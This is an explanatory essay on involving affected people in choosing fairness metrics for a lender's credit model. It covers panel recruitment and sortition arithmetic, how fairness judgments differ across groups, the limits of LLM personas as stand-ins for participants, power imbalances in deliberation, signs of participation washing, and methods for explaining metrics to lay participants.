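### People who are easy to miss

Recruiting participants only from the lender's customer database leaves out everyone who never applied. Some of those people have no credit history, and others stayed away because they expected a refusal. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, warn of a similar effect in welfare, where people who need benefits may not apply for fear of being falsely accused of fraud. Applicants whom the lender refused are in the database, but they have no repayment record for the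 model to learn from. If the panel leaves them out too, this gap in the data may go unmentioned.

One score can affect several people. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff screen reports of child abuse with a tool that uses data about the child, the parents, any legal guardians and the alleged perpetrator, according to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021). A loan may involve a partner or guarantor, and a default affects the borrower's children. Recommender systems affect the people whose videos or dating profiles they suggest, as well as the people who receive the suggestions. Smith (2025), in *Measuring the Immeasurable*, therefore studied content creators and dating-app users alongside ordinary users.

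Frontline staff have their own interests. *Fair by design* (2024) finds that fairness researchers usually consider only the people the predictions are about. In healthcare, they ask how clinicians' use of a system might harm some patients, but rarely whether the system is fair to the clinicians. A loan officer might reasonably ask who takes the blame if the officer overrules the model and the applicant then defaults.

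People without legal status have good reason to avoid any process that records their names, and a random draw from the electoral register can't include them. The convener can approach them through an organisation they trust and let them take part without giving their names.

*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) warns that AI developers risk frustrating people who have a less direct stake than the usual affected community. But 24 seats are too few for everyone with some connection to a loan, so the convener has to rank people by how badly an error would hurt them and how easily they could recover. The ranking shouldn't exclude group A. Curto and Comim include members of dominant groups whenever the system affects them, and some ways of equalising approvals would deny loans to creditworthy people in A.

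### Ways to fill the seats

| Method | Whom it represents | Whom it loses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | People who care enough to volunteer | People short of time, confidence or trust | Little money |
| Delegates of organisations | Organised groups and their members | People without an organisation, and dissenters inside one | Little money, but delegates need time to consult members |
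| Stratified random selection | A cross-section of the population on the features the convener chose | People missing from the register, and people who ignore the invitation | Thousands of invitations and several days' pay for each member |
| Paid online panel | People who take surveys for money | Older, less educated and offline people | A few dollars per person |
| Standing council | People the council already serves, with knowledge of earlier decisions | People whom only the new system affects | A permanent budget and staff |

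An open call can easily produce a lopsided group, as it did in WeBuildAI, where people connected with a food-donation charity helped design its matching algorithm. A standing council avoids having to train new people for every project, though its members may come to think like the officials they advise. Amsterdam has a Participation Council for welfare, and *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) mentions permanent citizens' assemblies in Brussels and Paris.

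Online panels are cheap and quick, but they often miss the people a system affects most. Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, paid American crowdworkers $2.42 each to compare hypothetical job-matching models, so the 837 usable responses cost about $2,000. The participants were 89% White and 67% male, and none were out of work, even though the study was about fairness in job matching.

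Even careful recruitment can leave some groups underrepresented. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, 2020) made a special effort to recruit conservatives, men, former jurors, crime victims and people who had been to prison for a survey about bail. Even so, 61% of their 329 participants had a degree, compared with 30% in the census, and only 11% were 55 or older, compared with 28%. Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (*Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, 2025) used a panel matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. They stopped at 1,975 people instead of 2,000 because they could not fill some quotas, such as the one for Asian women over 58.

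Random selection of panel members, called sortition, costs much more per person. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) reports that more than 40 organisations in over 25 countries run citizens' assemblies this way. Organisers typically invite many people and draw the panel from those who volunteer. Suppose the lender sends 10,000 letters at €1 each and pays 24 members €150 a day for six days. That comes to €31,600, or about 8% of the €400,000 development budget, before travel, childcare, interpreters and a facilitator.

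### The arithmetic of a small panel

A fair lottery can easily leave out a small group. If a group makes up a share p of the population and the panel has n members, the chance that nobody from the group gets a seat is

$$P(\text{no seat}) = (1-p)^n$$

A randomly selected panel of 24 has a 29% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. For a panel of 12, the chance is 54%. The panel would need at least 59 members to bring the chance below 5%. With three separate groups of that size, a panel of 24 has a 66% chance of missing at least one of them.

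These figures assume that everyone accepts the invitation. Suppose instead that only 1% of the small group volunteer, perhaps because they distrust the lender, compared with 3% of everyone else. If 10,000 people are invited, 5 people from the small group and 285 others volunteer. A random draw of 24 from these 290 now has a 65% chance of including no one from the small group.

Stratified selection fixes this by dividing the population into groups and drawing a set number from each. The 5% group's proportional share of the 24 seats is 1.2, which rounds to one. A convener might reserve two seats instead, because one person may fall ill and can't show the panel that people in the group disagree with each other. The group would then hold 8.3% of the seats, and each member's chance of selection would be 1.7 times that of anyone else in the population. The gap is much wider among the volunteers,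 where each of the group's five would have a 40% chance of a seat, compared with 8% for the other 285. That gives people a reason to claim membership falsely, so the convener has to decide what proof to ask for.

Each group that gets reserved seats makes the panel less proportional. If six groups, each 5% of the population, had two seats each on a panel of 24, together they would hold half the seats with 30% of the population. The other 70% would have 12 seats instead of about 17. A convener should therefore reserve seats for groups that the system could harm in some particular way, not for every census category. Two people can't show what most of a small group thinks, however the convener picks them, so a separate survey is a better way to find out.

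Quotas on single features can also miss people who belong to two groups. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that proportional numbers of women and of young people don't guarantee any particular number of young women. If the quotas are twelve women and six young people, a panel can meet both even if all six young people are men. Setting a quota for every combination soon becomes impossible as features are added. Two genders, three age bands, four ethnic groups and two loan outcomes make 48 combinations, twice the number of seats.

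Many different panels can satisfy the convener's quotas, and the method of choosing among them affects each volunteer's chance of selection. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias* found that procedures in use at the time didn't guarantee volunteers any minimum chance. Newer algorithms make the chances as equal as the quotas allow, according to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024). The method in *Maximally Random Sortition* instead spreads the probability as evenly as possible over all the panels that meet the quotas, which leaves fewer hidden choices to the software. This method is harder to rig than a procedure nobody can explain, and the convener has to defend only the quotas.

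### Speaking for a group and belonging to it

A delegate from a debt charity can speak for borrowers because an organisation chose the delegate and can replace them. But the delegate may never have been short of money, and sympathetic outsiders can be wrong about what a group wants. A borrower who gets a seat by lottery has first-hand experience but no authority to agree to anything on other borrowers' behalf.

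Dong and colleagues tested this on welfare. They asked 987 Americans, a fifth of them claimants, whether a public servant or an AI program should decide a claim, on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The AI was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more claims. Half the participants answered for themselves, and among them claimants' answers averaged 5.9 points lower than non-claimants'. The rest predicted the answers of the group they didn't belong to, and non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points.

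In a second study, 1,462 people in Britain earned a few pence for each accurate prediction. Claimants were again less willing to accept AI, by 5.7 points, and non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points. Non-claimants did not predict noticeably better if they knew claimants personally, had claimed other benefits in the past, or expected to claim in the future. Claimants' predictions about non-claimants were off by only 0.9 points, which could be chance.

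Dong and colleagues conclude that claimants understand non-claimants better than the reverse, but the evidence is mixed. Claimants misjudged non-claimants by 4.8 points in the first study, and in the third study both groups misjudged how much the other cared about accuracy. The evidence that non-claimants misjudge claimants is more consistent, although the errors are modest. Claimants in the third study also gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, so a well-meaning advocate who pressed for faster decisions would have promoted something claimants valued less than non-claimants did.

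Recruiting people who share a label with those affected, such as "parent", isn't enough either. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions*, researchers interviewed eight social workers or social-work students and four parents about predicting child maltreatment, and found no difference between the two groups' answers. But they recruited the parents through their own social media and parent groups, and did not specifically look for parents whom an agency had investigated. With only four parents recruited this way, the study provides very little evidence of what families under investigation would think.

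A mixed panel makes sense for the lender. Sixteen seats could go by lottery to past applicants, split evenly between people the lender approved and people it refused. Two seats each could go to people who have never had a credit file, delegates of consumer organisations, loan officers and managers. A minority that makes up 5% of past applicants would have a 44% chance of getting none of the sixteen lottery seats, so the lender should reserve two of them for that group. If decisions need a two-thirds majority, the four staff members could not block one on their own.

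### How much fairness judgments differ between people

*I think this is fair* (2025) reports that people subject to AI decisions still have almost no effective way to take part in assessing whether those decisions are fair. The choice of participants matters because, as *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) notes, stakeholders' ideas of fairness often differ from those experts use in practice.

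*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022) compared 140 AI practitioners with a sample of 516 people matched to the US census and 607 crowdworkers. Practitioners were more likely than the public to put fairness among their five most important values, and less likely to choose safety or performance. When fairness conflicted with performance, the public split almost evenly. Political leaning may explain much of the difference between the groups, since 52% of the practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and liberal participants were 15.5% more likely to choose fairness over performance.

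The type of system mattered more than the participants' profession. People tended to favour fairness for a bank's loan model but performance for a medical one. System type, profession, demographics, politics and experience together explained only 8% of the variation in answers about fairness and performance, so most of the disagreement was between people whom a quota would treat as interchangeable. Yokota and Nakao grouped their participants by preferred metrics rather than by job or ethnicity, and ended up with five groups.

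Political disagreement is sharpest over whether a system should favour people who have suffered discrimination. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked 1,193 Americans to rate a hiring or bail algorithm that treated similar people alike, favoured historically marginalised groups, or favoured historically privileged ones. People across the political spectrum liked equal treatment and disliked favouring the privileged. In the hiring study, liberals rated the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups about as highly as equal treatment, but conservatives rated it as badly as the one that favoured the privileged. In the bail study, the split was between White participants and everyone else.

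These differences were small compared with the effect of what the algorithm did, which accounted for 19% of the variation in fairness ratings for hiring and 24% for bail. The way that effect varied with politics in hiring, or with race in bail, accounted for about 2%. Gender made no significant difference to how people rated the different algorithms. Telling participants about historical injustice didn't change their ratings either, so a convener can't expect a short briefing to make up for an unbalanced panel.

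Mourali and colleagues found a partisan split over accuracy as well. Their 1,975 participants chose between a more accurate algorithm that ignored group membership and a less accurate one that reduced the gap between groups. They chose the less accurate one in 53.5% of 23,700 cases, but Democrats tended to favour it and Republicans the more accurate one. A lender that recruited from only one party could mistake a narrow majority for a consensus.

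Direct experience can matter too. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how fair it was to use each of eight facts about a defendant in bail decisions. People who had attended a bail hearing gave ratings 0.8 points lower for juvenile felonies and 0.7 points lower for juvenile misdemeanours, but only about 48 participants had attended one, and the study can't show that the hearing caused the difference. The most conservative participants rated using the eight facts about one point fairer on average than the most liberal, but liberals and conservatives ranked the facts by fairness in nearly the same order. A change in the panel's politics might therefore affect how strict its rules are more than which practices it objects to most.

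Evidence on gender is less consistent. In two of the surveys in *Demographics and discussion influence views on algorithmic fairness* (2017), men were significantly more likely than women to put accuracy ahead of reducing racial disparities. Mourali and colleagues also found that gender predicted people's choices, but Lima and colleagues did not. Self-interest may predict people's views better than gender or race. The review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) cites two studies in which people judged an algorithm fairer when it decided in their favour. That is a good reason to have both approved and refused applicants on the panel.

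### Using language models as participants

Some researchers have proposed replacing or supplementing participants with personas, which are language models that answer as a particular kind of person, such as a low-income widow of 60. Personas cost very little, answer at any hour, and can stand in for people survey firms can't find. Early results were encouraging. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes one project that gave models people's backgrounds and reproduced the spread of opinion in real subgroups, and another that based its personas on two-hour interviews with a thousand people.

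Later studies found that personas represent minority views poorly. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that models exaggerated how common the main opinion was within a subgroup and sometimes erased minority opinions. If 60% of real applicants in group B preferred demographic parity and 40% preferred equal opportunity, simulated applicants might almost all prefer demographic parity, and the panel would miss the best objections from within B.

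Personas can also blur the differences between groups. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) picked pairs of groups whose real answers differed greatly and found that their personas often answered almost alike. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) found that models rating how stimulating videos were produced a false difference between age groups and understated a real one between women and men. Agreement with individual participants was only 0.14 even when the models had the correct personal details, and fell to 0.02 when the researchers shuffled those details.

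People who belong to several groups at once are particularly difficult to simulate. Rennard (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, found that models take account of only one or two dimensions of a combined identity. A persona of a young, disabled migrant woman might therefore answer much like a persona of a young woman. Personas also do badly where models have less training data. In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025), every model tested did much worse than real people on questions about Bangladeshi culture.

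Language models don't always simulate minorities worst. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that models playing nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas gave less varied and more stereotyped self-descriptions. But on opinion questions, the models came closest to the real answers of Black Americans and were furthest from those of White Americans. A convener therefore can't correct the results by assuming that the errors always go in the same direction. *UnexpectedParrots* also describes research in which different models gave significantly different answers to the same instructions, so a convener who tried several could keep the one with the most convenient answers.

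Better models may fix some of these errors, but a persona still can't lose a loan or hold the lender to its promises. *Justice After Identity* (2026) concludes that comparing many simulated viewpoints is useful but can't replace actual participation, and recommends combining them with input from people. It suggests checking personas against real people on how much members of a group disagree and what reasons they give, as well as on their average answer.

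Personas are most useful for preparation. *UnexpectedParrots* uses them to test a questionnaire before it goes to people, reading the models' reasoning to see whether simulated members of different groups understand a question the same way. The lender could test its explanation of equalised odds this way, then try the revised version on a dozen real applicants from each group before the panel first meets.

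## Managing unequal power among participants

A manager and a refused applicant each have one vote on the lender's panel of 24, but the manager has more influence. The manager helped write the agenda, understands the model, attends on full pay, and will still be there when the lender turns the panel's decision into code. The applicant may hope to borrow from the lender again. Each of these differences needs its own remedy. A fee for attending won't help the applicant understand the model, and an applicant who does understand it may still risk a future loan by criticising the lender.

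### Where the power lies

Whoever writes the agenda decides which options people can choose. If the lender asks the panel to rank three metrics, a member who would prefer smaller loans for risky applicants has no way to propose them. Critics call it "pseudo-participation" when people only select or evaluate options that designers have already defined (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023, *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*). An agenda that is too full also leaves too little time for discussion. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a citizens' committee for cultural funding that spent much of its workshop reading applications instead of debating them, even though members had to prepare beforehand.

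When the head of credit tells the panel that the model can't meet a five-point tolerance, members need enough technical knowledge to tell whether that means impossible, expensive or unwelcome. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes an "epistemic burden" on everyone in such a process, who must learn enough to question, reason and decide. Developers carry this burden too, since they may know little about living on an irregular income, but they are paid while they learn.

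Lack of money and time keeps some people away altogether. Birhane and colleagues observe that the people left out are typically the worst-off, including those with low literacy and those too busy to look for ways to take part. Online meetings save travel, but some people have no quiet room at home or struggle with the technology (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026, *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*).

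Dependence on the convener is harder to see. A benefits office that asks claimants whether its fraud model is fair can also stop their income. Even if nobody threatens them, a claimant may keep quiet about the casual work that explains why the model flagged the claim, so the office never learns what caused the error. Staff and charities can also depend on the convener. The lender's two loan officers sit on the panel with two managers, and a debt charity may rely on the lender's donations.

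The convener holds almost all the power over what happens after the panel ends. The lender's staff choose the test data, interpret any ambiguous wording and schedule the work. One researcher interviewed by Delgado and colleagues described feeling "a little jaded" about companies' willingness to change course.

Social status also affects who speaks and whom the others take seriously. Researchers can measure this directly by recording discussions.

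### Who speaks and who sways the group

For *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (2012), Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker put 470 Americans into 94 groups of five. Each group had to choose the fairest way to share out money that its members would later earn. They varied the number of women in each group and whether the group decided by majority or unanimously. Every group voted by secret ballot and had no moderator. The table gives the average share of the talking per person, which would be 20% if everyone spoke equally.

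| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke about 60% as much as the average man in her group, and women spoke as much as men only when women outnumbered men four to one. A lone woman spoke more under unanimity, perhaps because the others needed her vote. A lone man also spoke more under unanimity, doing 29% of the talking. Differences in people's views about redistribution did not explain the gaps. Each combination of decision rule and gender mix had only six to ten groups, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

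People who talked more also seemed more influential. After the discussion, each member voted for the most influential person in the group. According to the study's statistical model, someone whose share of the talking was ten percentage points higher would get about 79% more votes. Groups may also let people they already respect talk more, so talking may not create the influence. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* that outnumbered women under majority rule faced more negative than positive interruptions, and that both the women and others then saw them as less influential.

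Carefully organised events also show gaps in speaking, but much weaker effects on opinions. In a Deliberative Poll, people answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing papers, discuss the issue in small groups, question experts, and answer the questionnaire again. At one such poll of young Americans in 2021, men who spoke talked 34% longer than women on the first day and 54% longer on the second, after allowing for race and education. On the first day, participants below bachelor's level had nearly four times the odds of saying nothing as those studying for a bachelor's degree. But groups moved towards their male members' starting opinions only 55% of the time, not much more often than chance. Across 21 Deliberative Polls, covering 2,601 group-issue pairs, groups moved towards the starting opinions of their male, richer or better-educated members slightly less than half the time.

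One explanation is that good arguments persuade people whoever makes them. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, recorded who said what to whom at a nationally representative event, and found that well-justified arguments made directly from one participant to another consistently predicted changes of opinion. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) also links opinion change to well-reasoned arguments. This suggests that participants with little status can still persuade others if they have a strong case and get the chance to make it.

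These polls offer the lender only limited reassurance, because participants in a Deliberative Poll give their opinions privately and don't have to agree on anything, while the lender's panel has to settle on one rule that will cost somebody money. Some people dominated the discussion in one of the teams that tried the EARN process for choosing a fairness metric.

### Remedies before and during the meetings

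Payment is the simplest remedy. At €150 a day for six days, the lender would pay its 24 members €21,600. Four of them are staff who already get a salary, so the lender could pay only the other 20 and spend the remaining €3,600 on childcare and similar costs. Gelauff and colleagues suggest stipends that people can use for faster internet, childcare or renting a room. An outside organisation should hold the money and pay members for each day they attend, whatever they say. The convener also needs to check that the payments won't reduce anyone's benefits. Payment helps people attend, but it won't make them speak equally. Everyone in the experiment by Karpowitz and colleagues earned money, and the gaps in speaking still appeared.

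Separate meetings let people with a common interest work out what they want before they meet anyone more powerful. Karpowitz and colleagues found that women talked longer in all-women groups than in mixed groups with a female majority. In *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), 76% of participants agreed that the decisions of like-minded groups reflected their preferences, compared with 55% for mixed groups. But like-minded people find it easier to agree, and the mixed groups met second, so this is weak evidence that separate meetings improve a joint decision. Separate meetings could also harden people's positions. The lender can reduce that risk by asking each group for questions and arguments, and leaving votes until everyone has met together. One extra day for the 20 members who aren't staff would cost €3,000 in fees.

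The panel would need at least three tables in the joint meetings, since *A New Heuristic Algorithm for Balanced Deliberation Groups* (2024) gives five to eight people as the typical size for small-group discussion. Scotland's citizens' assembly mixed its tables by political view, age and gender. If the lender mixed its tables as evenly as possible, however, it would separate the two members from its smallest minority. The results for lone women suggest seating those two together, but the experiment included only white, non-Hispanic people, so the results might not apply to other minorities.

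An independent facilitator can invite quiet members to speak and stop others from taking over. Software can do some of this too. Gelauff and colleagues describe a Stanford platform, used by more than 30,000 people, where participants queue to speak and the software limits the length of each turn and privately prompts people who have said little. The designers tried a queue that shared time slightly more equally, but people preferred a simpler one they could understand. In a Finnish trial, organisers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups, which suggests that software can produce these shifts without a human moderator. The trial doesn't show that either software or a moderator makes influence equal, and the 2021 poll with the large gaps in speaking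 time used the same platform.

A facilitator's neutrality can also leave false claims unchallenged. The guidelines for Deliberative Polls tell moderators not to add outside information or correct false statements. If the head of credit wrongly says that a metric is impossible, a facilitator who follows those rules will let the claim stand. The affected members therefore need their own expert, such as a statistician who can test the claim on the lender's data. Ten days at €800 a day would cost €8,000, or 2% of the development budget. Unions in the Scandinavian projects built up their own technical knowledge to bargain with employers, but that precedent doesn't show how much such help changes a decision. An expert can also steer the people who hired them, so members should meet without the expert before they vote.

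Anonymity can protect people who depend on the convener and make status less visible. *Demographics and (Equal?) Voice* notes that online platforms can hide signs of race, age and gender and prevent interruptions. But anonymous discussion may be less careful. Gelauff and colleagues cite a review that found that identifying people improves civility and reasoning but may reduce participation. Members of a panel of 24 will also recognise each other from their stories, and a story such as being refused a loan after a divorce may be a member's best evidence. Hiding a benefits claimant's name from the benefits office may be enough. An outside organisation can recruit claimants, keep their names and pass on their evidence. The experiment by Karpowitz and colleagues showed that a secret ballot protects votes but not speech.

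### Remedies that limit the convener

Participants can share control of the agenda if they may add items, change the order and extend a discussion. On the Stanford platform, groups can vote on procedural questions. The lender could reserve one of its six days for topics that the affected members choose, but it would lose a day it had planned for something else. More time would also help. The lender's panel has 42 hours, over six seven-hour days. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes an assembly with 60 hours of deliberation in which some members still feel pressed for time on complex questions.

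Reserved seats may not give a group enough votes to protect itself. The lender's mandate requires a two-thirds majority, which is 16 of 24 votes. Eight members are applicants the lender refused, so the other 16 could adopt a rule that all eight oppose. The mandate could also require at least five of those eight to agree. Four of them could then block a rule, and the decision might go to the arbitrator more often. Requiring unanimity would also protect refused applicants, but it would give every manager a veto. The figures for lone men suggest that unanimity might also help managers in the discussion.

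A duty to answer in writing makes it harder to ignore a recommendation quietly. The lender's mandate gives it 30 days to respond. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) reports that in Ireland a parliamentary committee reviews citizens' assemblies' recommendations and reports to the government, although the recommendations aren't always binding. It also notes that policymakers often see only recommendations with more than 75% support. On the lender's panel, that filter would remove a proposal with 18 votes out of 24, which is exactly 75%. The lender should answer every proposal that at least a quarter of the members support, including those that failed. This takes some staff time, and a determined lender can still give a polite but empty answer, but outsiders can at least compare that answer with what the lender does next.

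The last protection is the right to leave and say why. Members who leave should keep their pay for the days they attended, and the lender should publish their reasons unedited. Confidentiality agreements can cover applicants' personal data and trade secrets but must not stop members from criticising the process. When a member leaves, the convener loses some legitimacy but the member loses their vote, so leaving works best as a threat or when several members do it together.

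### Critics of participatory AI

*Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work includes labelling images for low pay, solving the picture puzzles that websites use to detect bots, and producing data simply by using a service. Many people do this work without consent, credit or pay. The lender trained its model on past customers' repayments, so by this definition those customers took part in building the model long before the lender invited anyone to a panel. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask such people for consent, let them opt out and offer them compensation.

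Participation as consultation consists of short projects in which designers ask people for their views and then carry on alone. When cities require workshops before they approve a building, experts can hold them without taking anyone's needs into account. Participation as justice means long partnerships that tackle the causes of harm, for example by giving people ways to seek redress. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can do this well, and consider "design justice" almost an oxymoron in a corporate setting. They also object to scale, because a company earns more by selling the same model in new places, but learns little about the next place from consulting people in the last. If the lender sold its model to a bank in another country, the bank shouldn't rely on the agreement of the lender's panel.

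Birhane and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, support participation but argue that a process run by a private company cannot stand in for democratic politics, especially on matters such as the coercive enforcement of law. Participants in a company's workshop are there by invitation, without the rights that citizens hold in a democracy or decision-makers who must answer to them. The paper also warns against confusing inclusion with participation, since a person can belong to a group without ever speaking or voting. Because many of the benefits, such as confidence or new skills, are gradual and hard to measure, a cost-benefit analysis can make good participation look like a waste.

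Birhane and colleagues worry most about co-optation, in which a powerful organisation uses people's participation for its own ends. For example, in the 1920s British colonial governments ruled parts of Africa through local chiefs and used the arrangement to claim legitimacy. The researchers see a milder version of this risk in Masakhane, a volunteer network of over 400 people that built translation benchmarks for 39 African languages. Its members ran the project themselves and voted on meeting agendas, but companies with more computing power could still take the results and keep the profits.

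Delgado and colleagues measured how much power participants get in practice. They expanded their earlier review to 80 research papers that described designing an AI system with participatory methods, and classified what participants could do in each project.

| What the project allowed | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped to shape the user interface | 80 |
| Participants helped to shape the system's purpose | 8 |
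| Participants gave input on the model, its features, its objective or its decision thresholds | 8 |
| Participants could rule out using AI | 0 |
| Project leaders identified and chose the participants | 74 |
| Researchers met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Community members took part throughout the project | 3 |

A fairness objective belongs in the third row, so nine out of ten projects never involved participants in the kind of decision the lender's panel has to make. None of the projects discussed with participants early on how the process would work or what their role would be.

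Delgado and colleagues found no cases of participants ruling out AI, partly because of how they chose the papers. If participants had rejected a system at the start, the researchers would have had no design to write about. Published research may also differ from what companies and public agencies do. Participants had more say over the problem in the projects that Mushkani reviewed, but that review left out projects where they had no influence. Delgado and colleagues don't argue that participants should own every project. Their interviews suggest that many researchers wanted to share more power but lacked the time, money and authority to do so.

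### The case for imperfect participation

Some of those researchers defended modest efforts. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours but thought that was "better than nothing". This is plausible for finding errors, because one person with the right knowledge may be enough. An applicant might need only ten minutes to tell the lender that its records count a payment as missed when the bank's system had failed. The lender could correct the records without sharing any power. But people have to feel safe enough to speak, and someone at the lender has to act on what they say.

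The argument is much weaker for choosing a fairness metric, because two hours is barely enough to explain equalised odds, let alone weigh it against the alternatives. A rushed session could be worse than no session if the lender then told regulators that affected people had agreed to its choice of metric. Calling the session an interview would avoid most of that harm and keep the benefit of finding errors.

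Critics also have to consider what they could lose by refusing to take part. Birhane and colleagues regard refusal and silent protest as forms of participation, and cite Māori speakers in New Zealand who recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days. They kept the recordings from outside companies and insisted that Māori people should build any tools based on them. This refusal had force because the community owned recordings that companies wanted and could use them without the companies' help. Loan applicants rarely have anything comparable. If all eight rejected applicants left the panel, the lender could replace them or go ahead with the remaining members, and the final rule might treat people like them worse. Refusing makes more sense when the decision has already been made, or when a group can take its case to a court, a regulator or the press.

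The argument about democratic politics doesn't rule out a panel either, because legislatures have left most choices between fairness metrics open. If no panel makes those choices, the lender's staff will. A panel can reasonably decide how one lender uses its legal discretion, as long as nobody presents the decision as the public's consent.

### How to recognise participation washing

An outsider usually sees only the published report, and a final decision that matches the convener's first proposal proves little, because participants may have agreed with it. The surrounding documents are more revealing. An outsider should be suspicious if:

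- The convener signed the contract for the system, or announced a launch date, before the first meeting.
- No document from before the first meeting states what participants could decide, or the convener changed it afterwards.
- The convener alone chose the participants, the facilitator and the experts.
- Participants discussed the interface or the wording of letters, while staff settled the metric and the tolerance elsewhere.
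- The report gives attendance and satisfaction figures but can't name a proposal that the convener adopted, or explain why it rejected the others.
- The report records no disagreement, although the people involved had conflicting interests.
- Participants had to sign agreements that stop them from criticising the process, or some left and the report doesn't say why.
- The convener describes a survey, a user test or paid data labelling as "co-design".

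Several of these signs can have innocent explanations, such as a small budget or a legal deadline. The quickest way to check is to ask a few participants, including any who left, what they tried to change and what answer they got.

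## Explaining the options and finding out what participants want

Before the lender's panel can choose a fairness metric, its members have to understand the options, and the lender has to find out what they think. Elicitation means any method of finding out what a participant considers fair. Five methods are common:

| Method | What the participant sees | What the convener infers | How the inference can go wrong |
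|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining metrics | A description of each metric, often with a chart | The participant wants the metric they pick | The participant misreads the metric, or picks the least bad one on the list |
| Choosing between models | Two models' results for the same people | The participant wants the metric that best predicts their choices | A different metric, or a reason that isn't a metric at all, would predict the same choices |
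| Judging pairs of cases | Two people's files | How much each fact about a person should count | The participant fills in missing facts by guessing, or looks at only one difference |
| Marking single decisions | One person's file and the model's decision | What the model should have decided | "Unfair" may only mean "wrong" |
| Writing criteria | The data the model uses, with help to turn ideas into formulas | The participant wants what the formula requires | The formula doesn't achieve what the participant hopes |

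People who compare models, compare cases or mark decisions never name a metric, so the convener has to infer one from their choices. Explaining the metrics lets people choose one themselves, but only if they understand the explanations.

### Explaining metrics directly

For *I think this is fair*, researchers met individually with 30 people who had no AI training and showed them a simple model that rated applicants' credit as good or bad. The data covered 1,000 people in Germany, with 20 facts about each, such as age, savings and whether the person had a telephone. Participants picked the facts the model should not discriminate on. For each one, they chose one of eight fairness metrics or described their own, and set a tolerance. A session took almost two hours.

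The results cover 26 of the 30 participants. The other four wanted to judge whether the model used the right information to work out who could afford a loan, which didn't fit an exercise about the fairness of the model's outcomes.

The 26 participants picked six facts on average. Gender and foreign-worker status were each picked 21 times and age 20 times, but 15 people also picked having a telephone, which discrimination law does not protect. Twenty people used different metrics for different facts. Counterfactual fairness was the most popular metric, with 31 of the 128 choices, followed by participants' own metrics (28) and equal opportunity (20), while nobody chose demographic parity.

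Participants who used a standard metric also set strict limits. For the most common combinations of fact and metric, the average gap they would tolerate was between 3% and 6%, whereas AI experts often accept 10% or 20%. But the screen showed only how the model scored on each metric, not what a lender would have to give up to improve the score. Someone who asks for a 3% gap might accept 8% after seeing how many loans the lender would have to forgo to reach 3%.

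The researchers concluded from what participants said aloud that all of them had understood the metrics, though nine said this took considerable time and effort. People do less well without a researcher beside them. For *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) surveyed 147 people online. They described demographic parity as an everyday rule, for example about job offers to women and men, and asked nine questions about it, such as whether the rule always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. The average score was 6.2, and guessing would have scored about four. People who explained the rule wrongly in their own words averaged 4.2, little better than chance.

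Some low scores may have come from people who disagreed with the rule. Participants who said they applied only the rule averaged 7.1, compared with 4.9 for those who said they used their own ideas of what was right.

In a second survey of 349 people, Saha and colleagues tested several metrics and found that more educated people understood them better. Equal opportunity was significantly harder to understand when it was worded in terms of qualified people who were turned down. The lender could choose the harder wording without realizing it, because "approve 80% of creditworthy people in each group" and "refuse 20% of creditworthy people in each group" are the same requirement. People who scored lower on comprehension also tended to dislike the rule less, so a convener who explains a proposal badly may get fewer objections and mistake that for support.

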